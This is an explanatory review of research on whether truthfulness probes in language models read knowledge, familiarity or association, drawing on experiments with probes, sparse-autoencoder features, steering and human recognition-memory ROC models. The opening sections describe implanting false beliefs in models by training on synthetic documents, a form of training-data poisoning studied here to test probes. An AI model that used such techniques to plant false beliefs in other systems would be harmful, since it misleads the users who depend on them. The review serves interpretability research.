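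The claims differed in how strongly they conflicted with what the model had already learned. Some concerned events after its training data ended, and others were false versions of events that the data could have covered. "Subtle" claims were technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air. "Egregious" claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

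They trained a linear probe on 200 true and false statements about unrelated subjects, and checked that it also worked on other sets of simple statements. For each implanted claim, they gave the probe pairs of statements, one that agreed with the implant and one that agreed with the truth. They counted the implant as successful only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true one as false. Implants succeeded most of the time for every kind of claim except the egregious ones.

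A probe can therefore give a high score to a falsehood the model has learned and a low score to the corresponding truth, so for implanted claims it does not strictly measure truth. This is not a defect if the probe is meant to measure knowledge, but it means the probe may not expose falsehoods that were common in the training data.

It is harder to tell whether the probe responds to learning or only to exposure, because training on 40,000 documents also increases familiarity, association strength and fluency. Familiarity with the subject cannot explain the result, since the true and false statements in each pair concern the same subject. Familiarity with the individual claims is also a poor explanation for the low scores of the true ones, because training on the new documents did not undo the model's earlier exposure to them. But the documents may have associated the subject more strongly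 with the false answer than with the true one, and a probe that measured relative association strength would then reverse its scores.

Association could also explain why the egregious claims failed, even though the model read just as many documents about them. The model's original training would have contained far more text supporting the inverse square law than supporting any fact about Roman concrete, so the new association may have been too weak by comparison. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train one model on documents that assert a claim and another on documents that mention the same subject and answer equally often but deny the connection. If the probe scored the claim as true in both models, it would be reading association.

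A claim can get a high score without exposure in training. Slocum and colleagues also described false claims in a persuasive system prompt, without any further training, and this reversed the probe's classifications for most claims too. But the prompted models often abandoned the claim when another model argued against it, while the models trained on documents usually defended it. Since the probe gave the same classification in both cases, its score shows at most how the model represents a claim in the present context.

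A more demanding test gave more mixed results. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true and 20 false claims into Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 claims that they had not implanted, and trained each probe on 59 of the 60 to classify the remaining one. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods as false, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. So for most implanted falsehoods, there was still a direction that distinguished them from true claims, though the ordinary probe had not found it. That direction need not represent disbelief, because the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, and the probes may have picked up on this style.

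Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, went further by testing claims that were not in the training documents. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about roughly a thousand false claims and some true ones, each document preceded by its claim inside a special tag. They then put new false claims in the tag, translated hidden states from the middle layers into words, and counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" came up. They used this method in place of a truthfulness probe.

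In the original model, these words came up much more often when the tag contained a false claim. In the retrained model, they came up no more often for a false claim than for a true one, even though the model had never trained on that claim. The absence of these words is weaker evidence than a high truth score, since a model could be unsure without any of them appearing. But like the prompting result, it suggests that a model can represent a claim as true without having seen it many times.

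Sutradhar and Roger also examined models that had each trained on documents about a single false claim. In these models, the words for falsity stayed rare for the implanted claim but still appeared for other false claims. The models had also become worse at telling real things from invented ones when asked. If recognizing false claims and recognizing real things depended on the same familiarity signal, we would expect both to decline together. The comparison is only suggestive, because the first was measured from the models' hidden states and the second from their answers.

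## Reworded, fictional and invented statements

Odd wording makes a sentence less fluent, but it doesn't change how familiar the subject is or what the model has learned about it. A probe that reads knowledge should therefore still separate true sentences from false ones when they contain a typo or an unusual word order. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this in ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In most of them, the separation got worse as the wording became stranger.

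### Measuring how strange the wording is

Haller and colleagues used Azaria and Mitchell's true and false sentences. They also used questions from MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), OpenBookQA (school science) and TruthfulQA, pairing each question with one of its candidate answers. They added one to five typos per statement, inserted stray punctuation, rearranged sentences into Yoda's word order ("Much to learn, you still have"), and translated the text into French and Spanish.

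They used perplexity to measure how far each version was from the model's training text. For a text of N tokens, u₁ to u_N,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁))

where P is the probability the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If three tokens have the probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the perplexity is 4.6. On average, the model is then as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.6 equally likely tokens. If a typo lowers the last probability to 0.001, the perplexity rises to 21.5.

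Perplexity measures exposure only indirectly, so Haller and colleagues checked it against OLMo's public training data. Sentence versions with higher perplexity tended to contain six-token sequences that were rarer in the data (correlation −0.69). But perplexity misses some kinds of distance from the training data. Translating the sentences clearly lowered the probes' AUROC without measurably raising perplexity.

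### Why they retrained the probes

When a probe trained on clean sentences fails on sentences with typos, the model may still represent truth, but along a different direction. Suppose each hidden state is just two numbers, with true sentences at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0). If typos move them to (0, 1) and (0, −1), a probe that uses only the first number drops to an AUROC of 0.5, although the two groups are as far apart as before. A new probe trained on the sentences with typos would use the second number and separate true from false perfectly.

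Haller and colleagues therefore trained new probes on each altered version and tested them on other statements with the same alteration. A low AUROC then means that no direction this kind of probe could use separates true from false statements in the altered text. Retrained probes separated true from false as well on negated statements as on the originals, which suggests that some earlier failures on negation came from how researchers had trained the probes.

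The layer was chosen using the original statements, so another layer might have worked better for the altered ones, especially the translations.

### How quickly AUROC fell

For each model, Haller and colleagues fitted a line relating AUROC to average perplexity. A steeper negative slope means AUROC fell faster as perplexity rose. The table gives the slopes for Llama-3.1-8B, including one for the model's own judgement when asked whether a statement was correct.

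| Method | Simple statements | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | −0.46 | −0.42 | −0.87 | −1.89 |
| Non-linear probe | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| Model's own judgement | −0.64 | −1.25 | −0.78 | −1.95 |

(For simple statements, the paper's main text gives each of the two probes the other's slope, but this does not change the conclusion.) All three methods started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the simple statements, so a weak start does not explain the decline.

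The sizes of the slopes are hard to interpret. Haller and colleagues call the slopes standardised, but with a single predictor a fully standardised slope is a correlation and cannot go below −1, so these must be on some other scale. A flat slope also doesn't necessarily mean that the representation is robust. On MMLU's virology questions, the slope was only −0.05, but the AUROC started at 0.59 and so had little room to fall.

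They also looked separately at the MMLU questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. The probe's AUROC was higher on these questions, but it fell about as fast, with a slope of −0.67 compared with −0.53 for all questions. Being able to answer a question therefore did not make the representation more robust. However, they selected these questions using the original wording, and the model may not have been able to answer the altered versions. In that case, the probe and the model would have failed together.

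### Familiar wording or damaged input

Haller and colleagues conclude that models rely on superficial resemblance to their training data to determine whether a statement is true. In this view, a model trained on many sentences like "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba" represents that sentence as true but has not learned the fact in a form that carries over to other wordings.

A less interesting explanation is that damaged input degrades every signal. A typo can split a name into unfamiliar tokens, so the model no longer identifies the subject. Even random noise in a probe's scores would lower AUROC. Suppose the scores for true and false statements are normally distributed, with averages two standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. If typos don't change the averages but add independent noise with twice the original standard deviation, the AUROC falls to 0.74.

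Reordering leaves the words intact and still lowers AUROC, so damage to words cannot explain every drop. But reordering also changes which word comes last, and the probes read the hidden state at the last token. In "A city in Aruba, Oranjestad is", the last word is "is" rather than the answer. Orgad and colleagues found that the choice of token can matter a lot. Translation keeps the text fluent, though machine translation can introduce errors.

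The results for Llama-3.1-70B count against the strongest version of Haller and colleagues' conclusion. On the simple statements, its non-linear probe had the steepest slope of any model, at −1.53, but the slope for the model's own judgement was only −0.37. That judgement was also more robust than the probe on the other three datasets. Unless the model already judged the original text poorly, it could still assess many altered statements that the probe could not classify correctly.

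Researchers could separate the two explanations by training probes for other properties, such as whether a city is in Europe or Asia, on the same altered sentences. These properties should start at about the same AUROC as truth, because it takes more noise to lower the AUROC of an easy property. If their AUROCs fell as fast as truth's, damage would be enough to explain the result. If their AUROCs stayed high, the model would still be representing what the sentence was about while its representation of truth degraded. Haller and colleagues did not run this control, so their results show that probes are sensitive to wording, but not that unfamiliarity is the cause.

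### Fictional places and invented ones

Researchers can also keep the wording fixed and vary whether the things a statement names appeared in the model's training data. Dies, Maynard and colleagues did this in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), with statements about where cities are, what drugs treat and what words mean. They used true and false statements about real things, fictional statements that were probably in the training data, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", and invented ones, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". They generated the invented names randomly and checked that none belonged to anything real.

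The models did assign much lower probabilities to the invented names. In the city statements, Llama-3.3-70B gave the key words an average probability of 0.25 when the statement was true, 0.24 when false, 0.18 when fictional and 0.02 when invented.

Dies and colleagues tested how stable a probe's classification of true statements is when the training labels change. They first trained a linear probe to separate true statements, such as "The city of Surat is located in India", from everything else. They then relabelled the invented statements as true and trained a second probe on the same hidden states. They counted a retraction when the first probe classified a new true statement as true and the second did not. They repeated this with the fictional statements and, as a control, with random vectors that had the same average and spread as real hidden states.

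Letter patterns could have confounded the comparison, because the first invented names had almost the same letter-pair frequencies as real names and the fictional names did not. Dies and colleagues therefore made a second set of invented names that matched the letter-pair frequencies of the fictional names. The table gives the share of accepted true statements that the second probe rejected, pooled over 21 models.

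| Statements relabelled as true | Cities | Drugs | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, with letter patterns of real names | 0.8% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| Invented, with letter patterns of fictional names | 0.9% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Fictional | 2.2% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| Random vectors | 1.9% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

The two sets of invented names gave similar results, so letter patterns do not seem to matter much. Familiarity does not seem to matter much either, because invented statements caused clearly more retractions than fictional ones only for drugs, where random vectors caused just as many as the invented statements. For cities, fictional statements caused more retractions than invented ones.

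These figures come from a revised version of the paper. In the first version, which covered 16 models, 47% of the accepted true statements were no longer accepted after relabelling the invented word definitions, compared with 6% after relabelling the fictional statements. The large change between versions is a good reason not to rely on the first version's contrast between the two.

The result also depends on the kind of probe. When Dies and colleagues instead used a probe based on the difference between the average hidden states of true and false statements, retractions were far more common, and the random vectors caused the most. They attribute this to the method's sensitivity to averages, not to the language models.

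In a parallel test with prompts, they gave a model up to 100 statements to treat as true, such as the one about Norminsk, and then asked it about real ones. They counted a belief as retracted if the model accepted a true statement without the list but rejected it with the list. Invented statements often caused the most retractions, and the contrast with fictional ones was clearer than with the probes. The ordering changed little when the lists were shorter or when the comparison prompt contained a list of ordinary true statements. But a long list of nonsense presented as fact may change how a model interprets its task, so these retractions don't necessarily reflect how it represents truth.

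### Why stability does not measure familiarity

Even a probe that ignores familiarity can change a lot when invented statements count as true. Suppose each hidden state records only whether the model has learned the fact and whether the names are familiar, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| Statement | Fact learned | Names familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Surat is in India | 1 | 1 |
| Palembang is in the Dominican Republic | 0 | 1 |
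| Norminsk is in Jamoates | 0 | 0 |

The original probe has to accept only the statement about Surat, and the best dividing line depends on the first number alone. If the statement about Norminsk also counts as true, the probe has to accept (1, 1) and (0, 0) but reject (0, 1). The best line then depends on the first number minus the second, which turns the probe's direction by 45 degrees. The statement about Surat is also closer to the new line, at a distance of 0.35 instead of 0.5, so small variations are more likely to push statements like it across. The retractions would show that hidden states record familiarity, which the new labels force the probe to use, but not that the original probe used it.

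A probe can also be perfectly stable because it tracks familiarity. If it classified any statement with familiar names as true, it would already classify the one about Bikini Bottom as true, so relabelling that statement as true would change nothing. A more direct test would train a probe only on true and false statements about real things, then compare its scores for fictional and invented statements without retraining it.

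Dies and colleagues also examined the true statements that the probes stopped classifying as true. They grouped these statements by their hidden states and had Claude Sonnet 4 describe each group. Rare or archaic words, such as "nard" and "ptomaine", were a recurring theme in 19 of the 21 models. This is only tentative evidence that the probes misclassify unfamiliar truths most easily, because the instructions to Claude listed rarity and familiarity among the patterns to look for. Other recurring themes, such as place names shared by several cities, had little to do with rarity.

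### Errors that another wording cures

When a model fails on text with typos, it may have trouble with either the fact or the text. Ordinary paraphrases avoid this ambiguity because they are as readable as the original question. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions and 36% persisted in every version of the question. In the remaining 2%, the model never answered correctly but expressed uncertainty at least once. The paraphrases did not appear to reveal the answer, since on average they made the right answer no more probable than the original question did.

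If a model corrects an error when the question is reworded, it has probably learned something about the fact. With many attempts, though, the correct answer could be luck. A model that guesses correctly 1% of the time would get at least one right answer in 30 independent attempts for 26% of questions. But both models tested did better than 1% on the typical semantic illusion. Gemma 3 12B got it right in about five of 30 wordings (17%), and Llama 3.1 8B in about four (13%). Both rates are still well short of Calderon and colleagues' requirement that most responses be correct.

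An error that persists is weaker evidence that the model never learned the fact, because some untested wording might still retrieve it. Adding paraphrases can turn a persistent error into a curable one but never the reverse, so Kim and colleagues treat the 36% as an upper bound on the share of errors where the model cannot retrieve the answer. Few of these errors are likely to be myths the model has learned. When an added instruction allowed "I don't know", persistent confident errors fell from 36% to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. A model that had firmly learned a myth would have little reason to express doubt.

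Detectors that use internal states may catch more of the persistent errors than of the curable ones because they detect whether the model has learned the fact, and the model has at least partly learned it when an error is curable. Detectors that respond to familiarity would show the same pattern if the persistent errors mostly concern obscure subjects, and Kim and colleagues did not match the two kinds of error for popularity.

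## Interventions on recognition features and information flow

A probe can show that a model's hidden states contain information about familiarity, but the model may not use that information. Researchers test whether it does by changing something inside the model and seeing whether its behaviour changes. They can steer the model by adding a chosen direction to its hidden states, or block some tokens from passing information to later ones. Most of these experiments measure refusals, because a model that mainly declines questions about obscure people must have some signal that sets those people apart.

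### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this signal in two Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to rebuild each hidden state from a large set of directions:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ + c

Each d is a fixed direction, each a measures how strongly that direction is present, and c is constant. Training penalises the network for using many directions at once, so almost all the a values are zero for any one hidden state. Researchers call these directions features, and can often tell what a feature represents from the texts that activate it.

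Ferrando and colleagues had the models complete sentences about basketball players, films, cities and songs, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They then scored each feature at the last token of the name by subtracting the share of unknown names on which it was active from the share of known names. A feature active on 90% of known names and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.8. To find features for unknown names, they reversed the subtraction. They kept the features with the highest minimum score across the four entity types.

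The best feature for known names was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the best one for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". To test whether these features affect refusals, Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of the smaller model on 100 questions about unknown entities. Without steering, the model refused some of the questions. Adding the unknown-name direction raised refusals to almost 100% for every type of entity, while adding the known-name direction lowered them slightly. They also edited the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply. In individual examples, steering made the model refuse a question about a famous player and invent facts about a nonexistent one. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

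The labels do not separate familiarity from knowledge. A model has probably seen a player's name more often if it can give two facts about the player than if it gets everything wrong. Familiar names about which the model can recall little would be the most useful cases, but these were either discarded as intermediate cases or labelled unknown.

The position of the name also limits what the features can represent. In "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", the name comes before the relation, so the text up to the end of the name doesn't indicate whether the sentence will be about the film's director or its year. Features at that position can represent how much the model has learned about the film in general, but not whether it has learned who directed it.

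Recognition may nevertheless help the model retrieve facts. Some parts of the model carry facts from the name to the last token, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced this attention even for known names. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) found that suppressing a single neuron in Qwen2.5-7B erased the model's recall of facts about one entity but not about others. For most entities, activating a single neuron was enough to recover correct facts, even when the text did not mention the entity. These neurons identify individual entities, whereas familiarity is the same kind of signal for all of them. The effects also varied between model families. But if recognising a name is a step in retrieving facts about the entity, a probe could depend on both recognition and knowledge.

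Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict wrong answers. They used a token between the question and the answer, and left out questions that the model refused. In a 2-billion-parameter chat model, the best feature separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active in ordinary text about undisclosed or unknown things, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. The feature could reflect knowledge of the specific fact, since the model has processed the whole question by that token. But fame could also explain the result, since page views alone gave an AUROC of about 0.81 over all errors in Cheang and colleagues' data.

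### A default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found related features in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximated part of the model's computation with a second network of 30 million features and traced which features influenced which others on individual prompts. They then tested the resulting explanations by changing features in the original model.

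One prompt asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, an unfamiliar name. Haiku apologised and said it could not find a record of him. When the researchers removed the chat format and gave it "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to complete, it answered "Pickleball". The tracing suggested that the chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball".

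Interventions supported most of this explanation. Activating the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport. Suppressing them in the Jordan prompt sometimes made the model produce words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport.

The same mechanism appears to have allowed a real error. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it declined to name one. Several of the "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model refuse. His name was familiar enough to prevent a refusal, even though the model did not correctly recall a paper by him. It probably produced the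 title by association, since both Karpathy and the paper are well known in deep learning. A truthfulness probe that relied on the same features would probably classify the wrong answer as true.

Lindsey and colleagues doubt that this mechanism shows much awareness of what the model knows. They write that, beyond telling familiar names from unfamiliar ones, the model may be "simply making a plausible guess of what it is likely to know about". They expect that more advanced models may have more sophisticated mechanisms, and several generations of models have come out since Haiku.

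Their explanation is also incomplete. Activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and most interventions had interesting effects only at strengths well above the features' normal activity. The method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes.

### Steering refusals in Gemma-4-12B

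Brzezinka measured how refusals change as steering gets stronger. The experiment used Gemma-4-12B, because the largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models never refused in 1,600 answers each. It covered 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Brzezinka subtracted the average layer-30 hidden state for the obscure and invented athletes from the average for the famous ones, then added multiples of this difference to every token's hidden state at that layer while the model answered.

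| Athletes | Refusal rate without steering | Steered towards unfamiliar | Steered towards familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Obscure | 0.81 | not reported | 0.00 |
| Invented | 0.64 | not reported | 0.00 |

For the obscure and invented athletes together, the refusal rate fell from 0.73 to 0.00, and the model wrote fluent, made-up biographies instead. Random directions of the same length never produced a refusal. These random directions always garbled the output at the strengths where the familiarity direction had its full effect.

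Brzezinka's changes were smaller than those in the Gemma 2 experiment, where Ferrando and colleagues added a vector about twice as long as the hidden state. Brzezinka's formula implies that the vector that made the model refuse every famous athlete was about 39% as long as the hidden state, and that 13% was enough to remove all refusals for the other athletes. But Brzezinka changed every token, while Ferrando and colleagues changed only the end of the name and the few tokens that close the user's message.

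The familiarity direction differs from the refusal direction. Brzezinka found the refusal direction at layer 44 by comparing refused with answered questions about the obscure and invented athletes. Its cosine similarity with the familiarity direction was only −0.14. Pushing against the refusal direction cut the refusal rate for these athletes from 0.73 to 0.36.

However, the experiment does not show that the model normally bases its refusals on familiarity. Among the obscure and invented athletes, the familiarity score at this depth barely predicted which ones the model refused (AUROC about 0.6), even though pushing the hidden states along the familiarity direction removed every refusal. Refusals also varied with the type of entity. In a larger set of questions, the model refused 52 to 64% of those about real people but only 3% of those about cities. Brzezinka acknowledges that showing the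 model normally relies on familiarity would require other interventions, such as changing only the prompt and testing on new names.

### Whether steering shows normal use

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this for the two Gemma 2 features from Ferrando and colleagues. Instead of adding a large vector, they gave each feature a value that it takes on real questions. They matched each question about a known entity with one about an unknown entity, and copied the feature's value from the unknown question into the known one. They call this installation and measure its strength as

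installation = (refusals after copying − refusals on known) / (refusals on unknown − refusals on known)

Suppose a model refuses 10% of questions about known entities and 60% of those about unknown ones. If copying the feature's value from the unknown-entity questions into the known-entity ones raises refusals on the latter to 15%, the installation strength is 0.05/0.50, or 0.1, so the feature accounts for a tenth of the normal difference. A second test, removal, copies the value in the other direction and measures how much of the difference disappears.

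Che and Li reproduced the strong effect of steering, but setting either feature to normal values produced only a small fraction of the difference in refusals. Refusals rose only when they pushed the unknown-name feature beyond its normal range. The test could detect effects of normal values, because it did so for a separate direction that controls refusals of instructions.

They also tried to use the known-name feature to improve recall. Models answer more accurately when a question uses an entity's common name than when it uses a rare alias. Copying the feature's value from the common name to the alias did not recover this advantage, so the feature alone does not give the model access to what it has learned.

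Refusals could still depend on familiarity despite these results, because changing one direction will have little effect if many directions carry the same information. That might also explain why editing the weights, which acts at every layer and token, reduced refusals so much. Che and Li repeated the tests with a direction from the difference between the average hidden states for known and unknown entities, which should capture more of the signal. In Llama 3.1 8B, installing this direction had a strong effect and removing it had a weak one. In Gemma 2, removing it had the stronger effect and installing it had a weak one. The evidence that models use familiarity when they refuse is mixed, and depends on the model and on how researchers represent familiarity.

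Refusals are also only indirect evidence about truthfulness probes. A linear probe's response to steering at its own layer and token can be calculated without an experiment. Adding αd to the hidden state h changes the probe's value before the logistic function, w · h + b, by exactly α(w · d). If the probe's weights w are at right angles to a familiarity direction d, steering along d will not change the probe's output, even if it makes the model refuse every question.

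### What a probe's verdict depends on

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, intervened on the model and recorded the probe's output instead of the model's answer. They used twelve models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen3 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and four question sets: PopQA, TriviaQA, HotpotQA (which requires combining facts) and Natural Questions (drawn from Google searches). For each set, they trained linear probes on 2,000 of each model's own answers and tested them on 2,000 others, excluding refusals.

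They first identified the words that mattered most. In "What is the capital of South Carolina?", these are "South Carolina" and "capital", and in the model's answer the key word is "Columbia". They then carried out three interventions.

In the first, attention knockout, they blocked all later tokens from attending to the key words of the question, in every layer up to the one the probe reads. If the probe's verdict changed from right to wrong or vice versa, they called it *question-anchored*; if it stayed the same, *answer-anchored*. Blocking random words of the question changed the probe's scores much less.

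In the second, token patching, they took questions that had been answered correctly and replaced the subject with that of another question, keeping the answer. Replacing South Carolina with Ohio, for example, makes the answer "Columbia" incorrect. The probe's prediction changed much more often for question-anchored answers than for answer-anchored ones.

The third experiment removed the question and ran the model on its answer alone. The probe's scores changed a lot for question-anchored answers but hardly at all for answer-anchored ones.

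The model had also learned more about the subjects of question-anchored answers, which were more often correct and concerned more popular entities. Answer-anchored answers were more common for rare entities. A probe can therefore sometimes assess whether an answer about an obscure person is correct without any information about who the person is. Luo and colleagues did not identify what the probe uses instead, but it might use how common the answer is or signs in the wording that the model was guessing.

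For question-anchored answers, the interventions do not show whether the probe reads familiarity, association strength or knowledge, because blocking "South Carolina" removes all three. Token patching is some evidence against familiarity with the subject, since the new subject may be just as familiar as the old one. But a randomly chosen subject tends to be less famous than the subject of a correct answer. Patching also doesn't separate association from knowledge, because "Columbia" usually has little connection with the new subject. Missouri would be a better replacement, because it has a well-known city called Columbia that is not its capital. The probe would then reject the answer if it read knowledge and still accept it if it read association.

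### Groups defined by a changed verdict

Luo and colleagues sorted the answers by whether knockout changed the verdict, which doesn't measure how much the verdict depended on the question. If knockout lowers a score from 0.55 to 0.45, the verdict flips and the answer counts as question-anchored. A drop from 0.98 to 0.55 is more than four times as large, but the answer counts as answer-anchored because the verdict stays the same.

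The sorting could also create some of the differences between the groups. Suppose a model gives 500 correct and 500 wrong answers, and a probe classifies 80% of each correctly. In an extreme case, blocking the question makes the probe classify every answer as wrong. Its verdict then flips for the 500 answers it had classified as correct, of which 400 are correct, and stays the same for the other 500, of which 100 are correct. Question-anchored answers would be 80% correct and answer-anchored ones 20%, even though there was only one pathway. The question-anchored answers would also concern more popular entities, because correct answers do. Patching would show the same split, since an answer already classified as wrong cannot flip to wrong. Comparing only answers with the same original verdict would remove this problem.

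Another result suggests that this extreme case is not the whole explanation. Luo and colleagues trained a classifier to predict an answer's group from the unaltered hidden states, and its AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.93 in the three models they highlight. If the groups had just repeated the probe's original verdicts, a linear classifier on the same hidden states should have predicted them almost perfectly.

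The first evidence for two pathways came from saliency rather than flipped verdicts. Luo and colleagues defined the saliency of an attention weight as the absolute value of the weight times the derivative of the probe's loss with respect to it. Saliency for attention to the question had two peaks, one of them near zero, which they took to represent verdicts that hardly depend on the question. But saliency can also be near zero just because the probe was confident and correct. With the usual loss for a logistic probe, the derivative is proportional to p − z, where p is the predicted probability and z is the true label, 0 or 1. If z is 1, this factor has a size of 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 0.4 when p is 0.6.

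Better detection is stronger evidence that the distinction is useful. Luo and colleagues trained one probe on each group and averaged the probes' scores, weighted by the predicted probability of each group. In Llama-3-8B, this raised AUROC from 0.89 to 0.92 on PopQA and from 0.70 to 0.75 on Natural Questions. Combining two ordinary probes raised it by no more than about 0.01. A second method, which adjusted the attention from the answer to the question according to the predicted group, reached 0.94 on PopQA and 0.79 on Natural Questions. Some of the gain could have come from both methods being more flexible than a single linear probe.

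### How far the two pathways resemble recollection and familiarity

The two pathways look similar to recollection and familiarity in the dual-process theory of memory. The probe's output tends to depend on how the answer relates to the question when the model has learned about the subject, and on something independent of that relation when it hasn't. Blocking attention to the question also resembles distracting people while they study, which reduces recollection more than familiarity.

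The answer-anchored pathway can't be reading familiarity with the subject if the probe's output stays the same without the question, unless the answer repeats the subject, as some long answers do. Familiarity with the subject, association and knowledge all have to come from the question, so the distinction between familiarity and knowledge falls mostly within the question-anchored group. That group could contain both the correct answer that Obama taught law in Chicago and the wrong answer that he was born there. When Cheang and colleagues blocked attention to the subject, the model's output changed a lot for both correct answers and associated errors.

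The sorting also puts each answer in only one group, while most two-process theories allow recollection and familiarity to occur together. If the question and the answer each provide enough evidence for a verdict, removing the question does not change the verdict, and the answer counts as answer-anchored. Suppose the question provides enough evidence for 60% of answers and the answer alone does for 50%, independently. Both would be enough for 30%, so knocking out the question would flip the verdict for only the other 30% and miss half of the cases in which the question provided enough evidence.

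Some theories treat recollection as all-or-none and familiarity as graded. Counting how many verdicts flip cannot show which kind of signal either pathway carries, because each verdict can only flip or stay the same.

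## ROC models of recognition memory

Graded scores carry more information than yes-or-no answers, and an ROC curve shows how the scores of two groups overlap at every threshold. If recollection is all-or-none and familiarity is graded, they should affect the curve's shape differently. Andrew Yonelinas built a model on this idea in the 1990s, but psychologists still disagree about whether explaining the curves requires two processes.

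### From confidence ratings to a curve

In the first of the 2001 experiments described earlier, students also rated each test word from 6 (sure it was old) to 1 (sure it was new). Yonelinas turned these ratings into an ROC curve by moving the cutoff between "old" and "new" one rating at a time. The table gives the results for words studied with full attention.

| Ratings counted as "old" | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
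|---|---|---|
| 6 only | .49 | .02 |
| 5 and 6 | .65 | .05 |
| 4 to 6 | .76 | .13 |
| 3 to 6 | .84 | .28 |
| 2 to 6 | .92 | .56 |

Each row is one point on the curve. Counting every rating as "old" would make both rates 1, so a scale with six ratings gives five useful points.

The students' curve is asymmetrical, higher on the left and lower on the right than a symmetrical curve would be. A symmetrical curve with a hit rate of .49 at a false-alarm rate of .02 would also have a hit rate of .98 at a false-alarm rate of .51, but the students' hit rate was only .92 even at a false-alarm rate of .56.

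Converting both rates to z-scores makes the asymmetry easier to measure. The z-score of a rate p is the value below which a proportion p of a standard normal distribution falls, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Plotting the z-scores gives a z-ROC, which has an overall slope of 1 if the original curve is symmetrical. A line fitted to the students' five points has a slope of about 0.63, near the low end of the 0.6 to 0.9 range that Yonelinas describes as typical.

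### Three models

All three models assume that the strengths of new items follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A person says "old" when an item's strength exceeds a threshold c. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, then

false alarms = Φ(−c)

In the *equal-variance* model, studying a word raises its strength by d′ on average and leaves the spread unchanged:

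hits = Φ(d′ − c)

Since −c is the z-score of the false-alarm rate, z(hits) = d′ + z(false alarms). The z-ROC is a straight line with a slope of 1 for any d′, so this model cannot produce the usual asymmetry.

The *unequal-variance* model gives old items a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ:

hits = Φ((μ − c)/σ)

The z-ROC is still straight, but its slope is 1/σ. A slope below 1 means that old items vary more than new ones.

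Yonelinas (1994), in *Receiver-Operating Characteristics in Recognition Memory*, proposed the *dual-process* model instead. A person recollects an old item with probability R and is then highly confident that it is old. Otherwise the person relies on familiarity, which follows the equal-variance model:

hits = R + (1 − R)Φ(d′ − c)

Recollection adds hits without adding false alarms. As the threshold becomes stricter, the false-alarm rate approaches 0 but the hit rate approaches R, which raises the left end of the curve. *Hoarding titmice predominantly use Familiarity, and not Recollection, when remembering cache locations* applies this model to birds' memory for hidden food. It explains that researchers need more than one point on the curve because a single hit rate and a single false-alarm rate cannot determine three unknowns (R, d′ and c).

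### Where the curves separate

The area under each curve follows from its formula:

- equal variance: AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)
- unequal variance: AUROC = Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²))
- dual process: AUROC = R + (1 − R)Φ(d′/√2)

All three models have an AUROC of 0.83 when d′ is 1.36 in the equal-variance model, μ is 1.68 and σ is 1.43 in the unequal-variance model, and R is 0.3 and d′ is 1 in the dual-process model. The table gives their hit rates at these values.

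| False-alarm rate | Dual process | Unequal variance | Equal variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 1% | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 5% | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| 10% | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 80% | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

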